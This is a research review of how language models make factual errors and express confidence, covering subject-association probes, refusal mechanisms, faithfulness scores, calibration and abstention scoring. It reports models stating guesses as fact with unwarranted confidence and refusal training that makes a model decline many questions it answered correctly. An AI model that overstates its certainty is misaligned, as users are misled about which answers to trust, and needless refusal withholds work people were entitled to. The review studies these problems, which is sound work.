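The divergence is 0 if the block changes nothing and ln 2 (about 0.69) if the two distributions have no outcome in common. Suppose there were only two possible birthplaces. If blocking Obama's name lowered the probability of Chicago from 90% to 10%, the divergence would be 0.37. If blocking Brenda Johnston's name lowered the probability of Portland from 10% to 8%, the divergence would be 0.0006.

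An error counted as associated if its divergence was higher than the average for the model's correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's. They were more common for famous people. For Llama, they rose from about 1% of all answers in the group of people with the fewest Wikipedia page views to 14% in the group with the most. Unassociated errors were still more common in the most-viewed group, at 34%.

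Associated errors looked much like correct answers inside the model. The activations at the person's name had about the same magnitude for both, but were up to about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors. By layer 25, the activations at the final token varied widely from one person to another for both correct answers and associated errors. They varied less for unassociated errors, as one would expect if the wording of the question influenced them more than the name did.

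### What the threshold decides

The average for correct answers is a demanding threshold, since many correct answers must fall below it. A wrong answer can rely on the subject as much as many correct answers do and still be classed as unassociated. The 14–16% is therefore more likely to understate than to overstate how many errors rely on the subject.

The threshold also makes the two kinds of error look more distinct than they may be. Errors just above and just below it depend on the name to almost the same degree. Moving the threshold and measuring how much the results change would show whether the errors form two groups or a continuous range.

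Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that associated errors resemble correct answers partly because attention from the name was used to define the groups. They therefore also corrupted the activations at the name and at the final token, which again affected associated errors and correct answers strongly and unassociated errors weakly. This supports their account, but the evidence isn't fully independent, because the name and the final token are the two ends of the path that the label measures.

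A large shift also doesn't show how the model relies on the name. A person's name can suggest their nationality or their father's surname. A model that has never encountered Brenda Johnston might guess that her father was called Johnston, and blocking her name would change that guess. An associated error can therefore be either a weak inference from the name or a false association with the person.

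The label also doesn't show whether the model has stored the correct answer. Missing knowledge probably explains most unassociated errors about obscure people, but a model could also fail to recall an answer it has stored and guess without much help from the name. In the Obama case, blocking his name could show where "Chicago" came from, but not whether "Honolulu" was also in the parameters. Finding that out would take source text, a cue or a comparison of the candidates' internal scores.

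### Why associated errors are hard to detect

Cheang and colleagues tested how well common methods distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score based on | Llama: unassociated | Llama: associated | Mistral: unassociated | Mistral: associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
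| Probe at the final token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Fame of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every method detected unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. At a cut-off of 0.5, the final-token probe for Llama detected 87% of unassociated errors and classified 93% of the right answers as correct. When trained and tested on associated errors, it detected 60% of the errors and classified 68% of the right answers as correct.

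The threshold probably contributes to this contrast. The associated errors all rely on the name more than average, while many of the correct answers rely on it less. A method that detects reliance on the name may therefore score the errors as high as the correct answers, or higher. This could be why the probability of the answer does slightly worse than chance.

Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that the labelling isn't the only cause of the problem. They grouped errors without blocking any of the model's computation, and their probes were also weak at detecting wrong answers that the model kept repeating. Their groups differ from the associated errors, but both contain errors that the model makes with some confidence.

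*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) targets stubborn errors with a different signal, the gradient at the named entity in an answer, which reflects how sensitive that part of the answer is to small changes. On HaluEval, a general hallucination benchmark, the method scored 0.738 with Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.656 for the best of six other methods. A test on errors sorted by how much they rely on the subject would be needed to tell whether the method solves the problem that Cheang and colleagues describe.

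### Confident mistakes and unsupported guesses

Llama was also less confident in its unassociated errors, spreading its probability over many possible answers rather than concentrating it on a few, as it did for associated errors and correct answers alike. The labelling may account for part of this difference, since blocking the name can cause a larger shift when the model starts with most of its probability on one answer.

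An unassociated error stated without hedging is therefore usually an overstatement, while an associated error stated that way is more often a confident mistake. Teaching a model to report its uncertainty would help more with unassociated errors, like the one about Brenda Johnston, than with associated errors, like the one about Obama.

These are tendencies, so the label can't replace a measurement of confidence. Blocking the name shows what an answer depends on, but a model can rely heavily on a name and still divide its probability between two cities it links to the person.

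### Training a model to refuse

Cheang and colleagues used refusal training to test the same contrast in the model's behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 errors, replacing each wrong answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. They trained one version on unassociated errors and another on associated ones, then tested both on new questions.

| Share of new questions refused | Trained on unassociated errors | Trained on associated errors |
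|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 23.5% |
| Associated errors | 28% | 33% |

The version trained on unassociated errors also refused 29.5% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. It therefore refused questions that had produced associated errors no more often than those answered correctly. It had learned to decline when the person was unfamiliar, which did not help it distinguish an associated error like Chicago from a correct answer like Honolulu.

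By a rough calculation, if those rates held for all 12,293 questions, correct answers would rise from 29% to about 51% of the answers given. The model would refuse to give about 6,400 wrong answers but would also lose about 1,000 correct ones. Users would see fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be confident, because associated errors would rise from 16% to about 43% of those that remained.

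The result covers two small models and one training recipe, a single pass over 2,000 examples. More varied training might do better. It would still need a signal that separates associated errors from correct answers, and the best signal in the detection tests had an AUROC of only 0.69.

### How recognising a name affects refusal

Some models decline questions about unfamiliar people, and interventions can show what controls that behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues found features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model recognises an entity's name. Even the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" activates the feature for unknown entities.

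They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost all of them, while removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature made refusals slightly rarer. The researchers had found these features in the base model, so post-training seems to have linked refusal to a recognition signal that already existed.

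The same signal affects recall. Some attention heads carry a person's attributes from the name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature, these heads attended less to the name, even if it was a known one. This suggests that a model may sometimes fail to retrieve a stored fact about a person because it recognises the name too weakly. The study didn't test this explanation on naturally occurring errors.

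The interventions were strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activations, and had smaller effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The labels were also approximate because, as Ferrando and colleagues note, a model could have guessed some attributes of an entity it didn't know or failed to recall attributes of one it knew.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, refuses to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user asks something, and a familiar name suppresses them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it can't find a record of Michael Batkin when asked the same question about him. Artificially strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question makes the model name an apparently random sport.

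This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a person but lacks the particular fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline instead. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, those features were inactive and the model declined without any intervention. So recognising a name can turn off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact, and the model then answers with something it associates with the person. The error about Obama and Chicago would fit this pattern, although no one has traced it in this model.

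The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is incomplete, because other parts of the computation must also influence whether the model answers. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

### Recognition without refusal

Newer models can recognise that a name is unfamiliar and still answer questions about it. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models with up to 14 billion parameters on Polish people and places, some of them invented. Probes could distinguish real names from invented ones in all four model families, but only Gemma-4-12B refused questions without being told to. Qwen3-14B answered confidently, although a strict grader marked only 16% of its answers correct even for the most popular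 tenth of the names.

In Gemma-4-12B, steering along a single familiarity direction in one layer was enough to control refusal. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%, while steering towards "familiar" lowered it for unknown names from 73% to 0%. Steering added no information about the unknown people, so the model's refusals were replaced with answers it had little basis for.

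The familiarity signal also predicted well which well-known athletes the unmodified model would refuse to describe. Among obscure and invented athletes, it hardly predicted refusals, but activations in the later layers did. Brzezinka concludes that familiarity is separate from the policy that turns it into a refusal. A model that fails to decline may therefore still have had an internal sign that the subject was unfamiliar.

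Brzezinka's earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), illustrates that a model's familiarity with a person doesn't show whether its claims about them will be accurate. A signal in the activations of Bielik, a family of Polish models, could reveal that a model was unfamiliar with the invented "Roman Lewandowicz", but not whether it was about to credit the footballer Robert Lewandowski with an invented world championship.

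Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default. The model refused 147 of 784 questions, and all 147 were about events after its training data ended. Nearly all the questions about such events mention a year, which may have prompted the refusals. The model refused none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. For example, when asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named the wrong actor. If a model refuses mainly because of dates, the fact that it answers a question about an older fact is only weak evidence that it knows the answer.

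Steering could make Qwen3-1.7B begin its replies to such questions with the opening words of a refusal, but only about a third of these replies ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. The proportion was about the same when Kazei supplied the opening words without changing the activations. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. The direction seems to control how the model starts its reply, not which facts it can recall. An intervention that produces more refusals may therefore have changed only the model's first few words, so researchers need to read the whole reply and check how the intervention affects questions the model can answer correctly.

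## Comparing how sure the model sounds with how sure it is

A probe or an intervention can reveal that an answer was a guess, but a guess isn't an overstatement if it's worded as a guess. To measure overstatement, researchers separately score how certain the wording sounds and how confident the model is, then compare the two.

### The faithfulness score

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced a widely used way to make this comparison. They treat a response as a list of claims and give each claim two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim with only the response to go on. A flat statement scores about 1, and phrases like "I think" lower the score. Confidence comes from asking the same question again, 20 times in their experiments, and counting the answers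 that contradict the claim:

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{further answers that contradict } A}{\text{all further answers}}$$

Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two scores, taken over the $n$ claims in the response:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\,\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\,\right|$$

Suppose a model says "Obama was born in Chicago" and 10 of the 20 further answers say Honolulu. Decisiveness is 1.0 and confidence is 0.5, so faithfulness is 1 − |1.0 − 0.5| = 0.5. If the model instead hedges in a way that a reader would take to mean a 50% chance, decisiveness falls to 0.5 and faithfulness rises to 1 − |0.5 − 0.5| = 1.

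| Response | Decisiveness | Contradicting answers | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Obama was born in Chicago." | 1.0 | 10 of 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "I think Obama was born in Chicago, but I'm not sure." | 0.5 | 10 of 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "Obama was born in Chicago." | 1.0 | None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "I think Obama was born in Chicago, but I'm not sure." | 0.5 | None | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The calculation doesn't use the true birthplace. It also penalizes too much hedging as heavily as too little, so the first and last rows get the same score. Measuring only overstatement requires keeping the sign of the gap, which is +0.5 in the first row and −0.5 in the last. Averaging can also hide an overstatement. If a response contains nine claims with no gap and one with a gap of 0.5, its faithfulness is 0.95.

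The score can reveal a weak inference only if the model's guess changes from one attempt to the next. If 18 of 20 further answers contradict "Portland", an unhedged statement that Brenda Johnston was born there scores only 0.1. But a model that always infers from Daniel Ceccaldi's name that he spoke Italian never contradicts itself, so its unhedged wrong answer gets the maximum score.

### How models score

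Yona and colleagues tested five chat models, from Gemini Nano to GPT-4, on two sets of factual questions. None of the models hedged when asked in the ordinary way, although the highest average confidence for any model on the harder set was only about 0.8.

Averaging the faithfulness scores over all answers would favour confident models, because a model that never hedges gets a score equal to its average confidence. The study therefore grouped the answers into ten confidence ranges and weighted each range equally. With this adjustment, a model that never hedges scores 0.5. The five models scored 0.52 to 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best result to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on the harder set, but most of the other results stayed below 0.6.

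A score above 0.5 doesn't establish that the hedges carry information. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every answer has the same decisiveness $d$, the average gap is

$$\frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

The gap is 0.5 for a model that states every answer flatly, but only 0.25 for one that adds "it's about fifty-fifty" to every answer. The second model would score 0.75, higher than any real model in the study, even though users couldn't tell from its hedges which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also need to check whether models are more decisive when they are more confident. In this study the correlation was weak, and models sometimes hedged when they were confident and answered flatly when they were not.

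A larger study, *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 models on ten datasets. The models averaged 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction to hedge, and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several prompts for each dataset. The study also found that decisiveness scores from Yona and colleagues' earlier prompt correlated at only 0.21 with human ratings of common hedges, compared with 0.67 for a revised version. This hardly affects the finding that models rarely hedge unprompted, since answers without hedges are easy to score, but it makes the 2024 figures for hedged answers less reliable.

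Models might also use hedges consistently but not in the way people do. A model could use "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.9, and a user who knew this could still learn something from the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they computed a model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

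For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on average for questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 for questions from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but partly because its average confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A hedge of any kind is therefore some evidence that a claim is a weak inference, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" adds little information.

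### Counting only confident errors as hallucinations

In their 2026 paper on metacognition, Yona and colleagues propose that the whole field aim to match a model's wording to its confidence. They would call an error a hallucination only if the model states it without appropriate qualification, as would Kim, Gal and colleagues.

Yona and colleagues base their argument on how poorly confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 60% confidence, and 60 are correct. If it declines to answer, it withholds the 60 correct answers along with the 40 errors. If it states them all without hedging, users get 40 confident errors. If it hedges them all suitably, users still get the 60 correct answers, and they know to treat the other 40 as hypotheses to check. Yona and colleagues compare this to the way patients trust a doctor who distinguishes a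 firm diagnosis from a suspicion, even though the doctor doesn't know everything.

They also argue that this goal is easier to reach than eliminating errors, because a faithful output only has to match the model's own state rather than the world, and the information about that state is already in the computation. "I am confident" would then have a definite meaning, namely that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again.

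The new definition changes what counts as a hallucination, but it doesn't make any answer more accurate. All 40 wrong answers in the example are still wrong, and a model could bring its hallucination rate close to zero without learning any new facts. Researchers who adopt the definition should therefore report the overall error rate as well.

Models might hedge everything, which Yona and colleagues agree would be useless because it wouldn't single out any error. They require each hedge to reflect the model's confidence in that answer, but the adjusted faithfulness score doesn't enforce this, since a model that hedges everything equally gets 0.75. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to imitate faithful wording by following a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a name is rare. Such a model would hedge about Brenda Johnston but not about Obama, even when its answers about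 him were divided.

Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers and may take hedging for incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal doesn't apply to creative work, and that in a long answer the model can flag a single date or line of code without hedging the rest. This limits the problem but doesn't show that users will accept hedges on factual questions. What users prefer may also differ from what helps them. According to Yona and colleagues, a 2024 user study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues suggests that hedges can reduce overreliance on a model's answers.

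Some researchers expect better probes to separate truth from error, which would make hedging less necessary. Yona and colleagues support that work but doubt that models represent the truth of every obscure fact, whereas models already have usable signals of confidence. Probes' poor results on associated errors support this doubt, although those results come from small models. The two approaches are compatible. If a probe showed that a model had stored "Honolulu" while answering "Chicago", correcting the answer would be better than hedging it.

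### Errors that faithful wording leaves in place

If all 20 further answers say Chicago, the flat, false claim that Obama was born there gets a perfect faithfulness score, and hedging it would lower the score. Faithful wording can't help with such an error because the model has no uncertainty to report. Faithful wording might make the error more harmful, since users who have learned to trust a model's hedges may check its flat answers less often.

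Yona and colleagues write that only more knowledge can fix these errors, which is true if the model lacks the fact. But Simhi and colleagues also found high-certainty errors on questions the models could otherwise answer, and better recall could be enough to fix those.

Post-training seems to make high-confidence errors more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual queries. The base models made 38 to 104 high-confidence errors each, or 0.2–0.5% of the queries, and usually gave their wrong answers low probabilities. The post-trained models made many more, and often gave invented answers a probability of 0.95 or higher. In Llama-3.1-8B, the expected calibration error rose from 0.018 to 0.262 with post-training.

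*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes two explanations for overconfidence from earlier research. The reward models used in post-training often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. Training on human preferences can also concentrate probability on one answer, leaving less for plausible alternatives. The chat format may contribute too. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are much more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer.

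This is a problem for the faithfulness score, which compares the model's wording with its current confidence. Suppose a base model gives Portland, the wrong answer, a 10% probability as Johnston's birthplace, and post-training raises it to 95% without adding any information about her. Repeated answers will now agree, so an unhedged answer of Portland will count as faithful. Yona and colleagues recognise this problem and note that the base model is often a better guide to what a model knows. For openly available models, a researcher could compare the wording with the confidence of both the base and post-trained versions.

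Post-training can improve some aspects of hedging, even if it worsens others. In *MetaFaith*, post-trained models were somewhat better than their base versions at following instructions to hedge. With the best prompts, Llama 3.1 8B had an adjusted score of 0.53 before post-training and 0.60 after.

### Which confidence should the wording match?

The argument that models can learn faithful wording assumes that a model has one internal confidence to report. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that how closely a model's wording matches its confidence depends on how researchers estimate that confidence. They studied models that write out long reasoning, scored the decisiveness of each step, and estimated confidence in three ways. Across whole responses, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63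 when they used token probabilities, but only 0.10 when they sampled each step again and checked whether the new versions agreed with the original.

The higher figure may partly reflect wording, since a cautious phrase can change token probabilities without changing the model's confidence in the claim. Agreement among repeated answers therefore seems the better starting point for deciding whether a factual claim is overstated.

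Training models to reason also changes how they sound. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary chat models with versions trained on worked solutions to mathematics and science problems. On graduate-level science questions, the average decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training. The trained model wrote more self-questioning and corrections, but an estimate of its confidence based on token probabilities and activations rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. A hesitant passage in a model's reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the final answer is a guess. These tasks called for reasoning, though, and closed-book questions might give a different result.

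### Too much detail as overstatement

A model can also reduce overstatement without hedging, by making a more general claim. Suppose 18 of 20 further answers contradict "Portland" as Johnston's birthplace, but only one names a city outside the United States. The model's confidence is then 0.1 for Portland and 0.95 for the United States. The model can say "She was born in the United States" with almost no hedging, and the user still learns something. A specific answer can therefore overstate what a model knows even without a word like "certainly".

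*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) studies whether language models fall back on general claims when they don't know the specifics. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation requires but assert only what they have grounds for. Someone who doesn't know exactly where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born might say "Australia" rather than guess a state or city.

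The researchers used about 4,500 facts about people, companies and products, such as where a person was born or which company owns a product. For each real name, another language model invented a similar one. They ran the tests on Pythia, a family of base models from 2023 with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could check how often a sample of the names occurred in it. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name occurred 112 to 1,989 times and the median invented name 0 to 2 times.

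A probe at the last token of the name distinguished real names from invented ones, with an AUROC above 0.90 for models with more than 2 billion parameters. A probe just before the answer predicted whether the answer would be specific, like "Victoria", or general, like "a region in Australia". This probe was no better than chance in the early layers but did well in the later ones. The models' activations therefore contained information about both how familiar the name was and how specific the answer would be.

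The first kind of information had little effect on their answers. The researchers examined answers from only the 1.4- and 12-billion-parameter models. Both overwhelmingly gave specific answers for real and invented names alike, and the answers about invented people were almost always unsupported.

A model might start on a specific answer by chance and then have to finish it. To rule this out, Srinivas and colleagues wrote true but general completions, such as "his hometown", and compared the probabilities the models assigned to these and to specific false ones. The smaller models assigned higher probability to the general completions, but the larger ones assigned higher probability to the specific false ones. Adding more context about the person strengthened the preference for specific answers.

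The comparison may exaggerate the problem, because a general completion can be improbable just because it is oddly worded. Few writers would say that Allan Peiper "was born in his hometown", so a model trained to predict text should give that phrase a low probability regardless of what it has learned about him. "Australia" would be a fairer general completion to test. These base models also had no post-training to make them truthful, and the completions they rate as most probable may simply be the kind that encyclopedias and news reports contain.

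The invented names are another problem, because the probe detects whether a name is unfamiliar, not whether a fact is missing. The study still gives fairly direct evidence that the models stated weak inferences as fact, since they could not have memorised the birthplaces of people who don't exist. Brzezinka tested newer models and found a similar gap between recognising an unfamiliar name and acting on it.

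The adjusted faithfulness score can't show whether chat models do better. Yona and colleagues told their five models to answer less specifically when unsure of the details, and the scores stayed at 0.51 to 0.54. But any model that never hedges scores about 0.5, however well supported its claims are. A model that replaced every doubtful city with the right country, still without hedging, would overstate much less but score about the same. The plain average, which rises with confidence, would show the improvement. Some researchers propose training models to choose the right level of detail.

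### Asking for a percentage

It might be simpler to ask the model how sure it is, by having it rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it answers. This works even when the developer doesn't provide token probabilities. But the model writes the rating, so the rating is another form of expressed confidence and can overstate intrinsic confidence just as an unhedged sentence can.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* reports such ratings for 14 chat models, tested in August 2026 without extended reasoning. The 3,000 questions were about invented entities, events after the models' training, obscure facts, and details the researchers had removed from a document. The table shows four of the models, and its last column gives the expected calibration error of the ratings for unhedged answers.

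| Model | Questions answered falsely without a hedge | Average gap between rating and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 16% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 | 32% | 55 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 74 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63% | 37 points |

GPT-5.4-mini gave many more unhedged false answers than Gemma, but its confidence ratings were closer to its accuracy. About 12% of its unhedged answers were correct. Its average rating for them was at most about 49%, because the average can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error. So the model stated these answers as facts but, when asked, gave them on average no more than an even chance of being correct. This is good evidence of overstatement, and it requires no repeated sampling. For Gemma, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 83%, so asking for a rating would have revealed much less.

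These figures don't represent ordinary use. A correct answer was impossible for half of the questions, so any rating above zero on those questions counted as an error.

It can also be unclear what a rating refers to. The researchers told the models to report 0 if they hadn't given a substantive answer, but the models did so for only some of their refusals, from 7% to 80% depending on the model. When it declined, Claude 5 Sonnet mostly gave high values such as 95–98%, plausibly because it was confident in its decision to decline. The researchers therefore left refusals out of the calibration figures.

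*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines what confidence ratings measure when the model does answer. The researchers had a model answer a question and rate its confidence. Later, they showed it the same answer and had it choose between passing the answer on to a user and replying "I don't know". They hadn't told the model about this choice when it gave the rating.

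In four models tested without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, the numerical ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68. Token probabilities, adjusted to improve their calibration, did better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. The ratings were usually better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was correct, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.20. For token probabilities, the median difference was about 0.02.

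This difference alone doesn't show that the ratings measure something besides correctness. If a model withheld every answer it had rated below some cut-off, its ratings would predict its choices perfectly, even if they were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's choices, but it predicted correctness at close to chance. The gap between predicting choices and predicting correctness also appeared in four reasoning models. Kumaran concludes that a rating mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer.

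*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between models' confidence ratings and token-based confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated ratings to a set of components that respond to whichever answer the model has chosen, largely regardless of whether it is correct. Reasoning models tend to use a narrow range of ratings, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this persists even when training rewards good calibration.

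A low rating is therefore useful evidence that an answer stated without hedging was a weak inference. A high rating is much weaker evidence that the answer was not a weak inference, because the model may also give a guess a high rating.

### Rhetorical force

How confident a text sounds depends on more than its hedges and percentages. Rhythm and emphasis can make a claim sound well founded, and a cautious phrase can be there only for effect. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tried to measure both in 225 argumentative essays. Experts wrote a third of them, non-experts wrote another third, and four recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the rest.

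Bakhshi distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty, such as "some studies suggest", from performed hesitancy, which sounds cautious but doesn't point to evidence or a limit. The models used performed hesitancy 0.114 times per sentence, about twice the rate of experts (0.057) and non-experts (0.058). They used genuine markers at a rate between those of the two human groups. They also used almost twice as many three-part parallel phrases as the experts did.

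A combined score rises with the number of rhetorical devices per sentence, $\rho$, and the rate of performed hesitancy, $\varepsilon_p$, and falls with the rate of genuine markers, $\varepsilon_g$:

$$\delta = \frac{\rho \times \varepsilon_p}{\varepsilon_g + 1}$$

The average was 0.017 for the models, 0.012 for non-experts and 0.009 for experts. A language model could do all the labelling, and Bakhshi didn't systematically check the labels against human judgements. The prompts also included an instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have changed how often the models hedged.

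The score describes only style, because the study didn't measure the accuracy of the claims or the models' confidence in them. It can suggest that a hedge in a long essay is decorative, but it can't detect the simplest overstatements. For example, "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland" scores zero because it contains no performed hesitancy.

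## When models decline to answer

A model can decline to answer instead of hedging. Researchers can learn from which answers it withholds when errors are penalized more heavily. Suppose a chatbot says that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, but declines the same question once the prompt warns that wrong answers lose points. If it still answers questions about well-known people, the warning hasn't just made it decline everything. The warning contains no information about Johnston, so the model must already have had some sign that "Portland" was doubtful and guessed because nothing discouraged it.

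If the model still answers "Portland" after the warning, it either had no such sign or didn't act on it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a separate measure of confidence and a scoring rule that specifies when an answer is worth the risk.

### The penalty rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability $c$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

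$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise.

If a model has confidence 0.3 in its answer, it should guess at $t = 0$, where a wrong answer carries no penalty and the expected score is 0.3. At $t = 0.5$, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and the model should abstain. The penalty rises to 3 points at $t = 0.75$ and 9 points at $t = 0.9$.

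Exams have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric, so that the model can adjust to it. Their version gives 1 point for a right answer, $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for an error. This is the penalty rule on a different scale, so the best policy doesn't change.

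To use the rule for diagnosis, a researcher tells the model to answer every question, then raises the threshold and records which questions it stops answering. Confidence has to be measured separately, for instance by checking how often repeated answers agree.

| What happens as the threshold rises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Mostly wrong answers disappear | The model had a usable signal and had been guessing by policy |
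| Low-confidence answers disappear, many of them right | The model acted on its confidence, but its confidence was a poor guide to correctness |
| Low-confidence answers stay | The model had a signal and didn't use it |
| Wrong answers with high confidence stay | The model had no sign of the error, as with a strong false association |
| Nearly everything disappears at every threshold | The model reacted to the wording of the prompt, or had very low confidence throughout |

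A model that declines to answer may still have the relevant knowledge. If it gives Honolulu and Chicago each a 50% chance of being Obama's birthplace, it should decline to name a city at a confidence threshold of $t = 0.75$, even though it has probably stored the right one.

### Why facts seen once predict errors

Some guesses go back to pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing writing with a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half random errors. Any language model can serve as a judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The model's error rate when it writes then has a lower limit:

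$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of statements that the judge gets wrong, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own text and the training text exceed the cut-off. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small.

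For people whose birthdays never appear in the training text, the judge can only guess, so it is wrong half the time, and doubling that gives an error rate near 100%. The middle term barely changes this, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses the fact that an unseen birthday is independent of everything the model has learned, as if someone had chosen the date after training ended.

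Alan Turing devised a method for estimating how often facts missing from a text will come up. The share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If a text mentions many people's birthdays only once, it probably leaves out many others.

Suppose the training data consists of 100 million answered birthday questions, 20 million of which occur only once. After corrections for sample size, the theorem implies that a calibrated pretrained model will almost certainly be wrong at least 18% of the time. The corrections grow as the sample shrinks, and with a few thousand questions the theorem no longer guarantees any minimum error rate.

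The supplement describes a learner that memorises every birthday it has seen, errs only on the unseen ones, and still has an error rate close to the theorem's limit. The theorem therefore allows a model to get a fact right after seeing it only once. Real models do worse than this learner. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models could recite a biography they had seen in a single version but could hardly answer questions about it.

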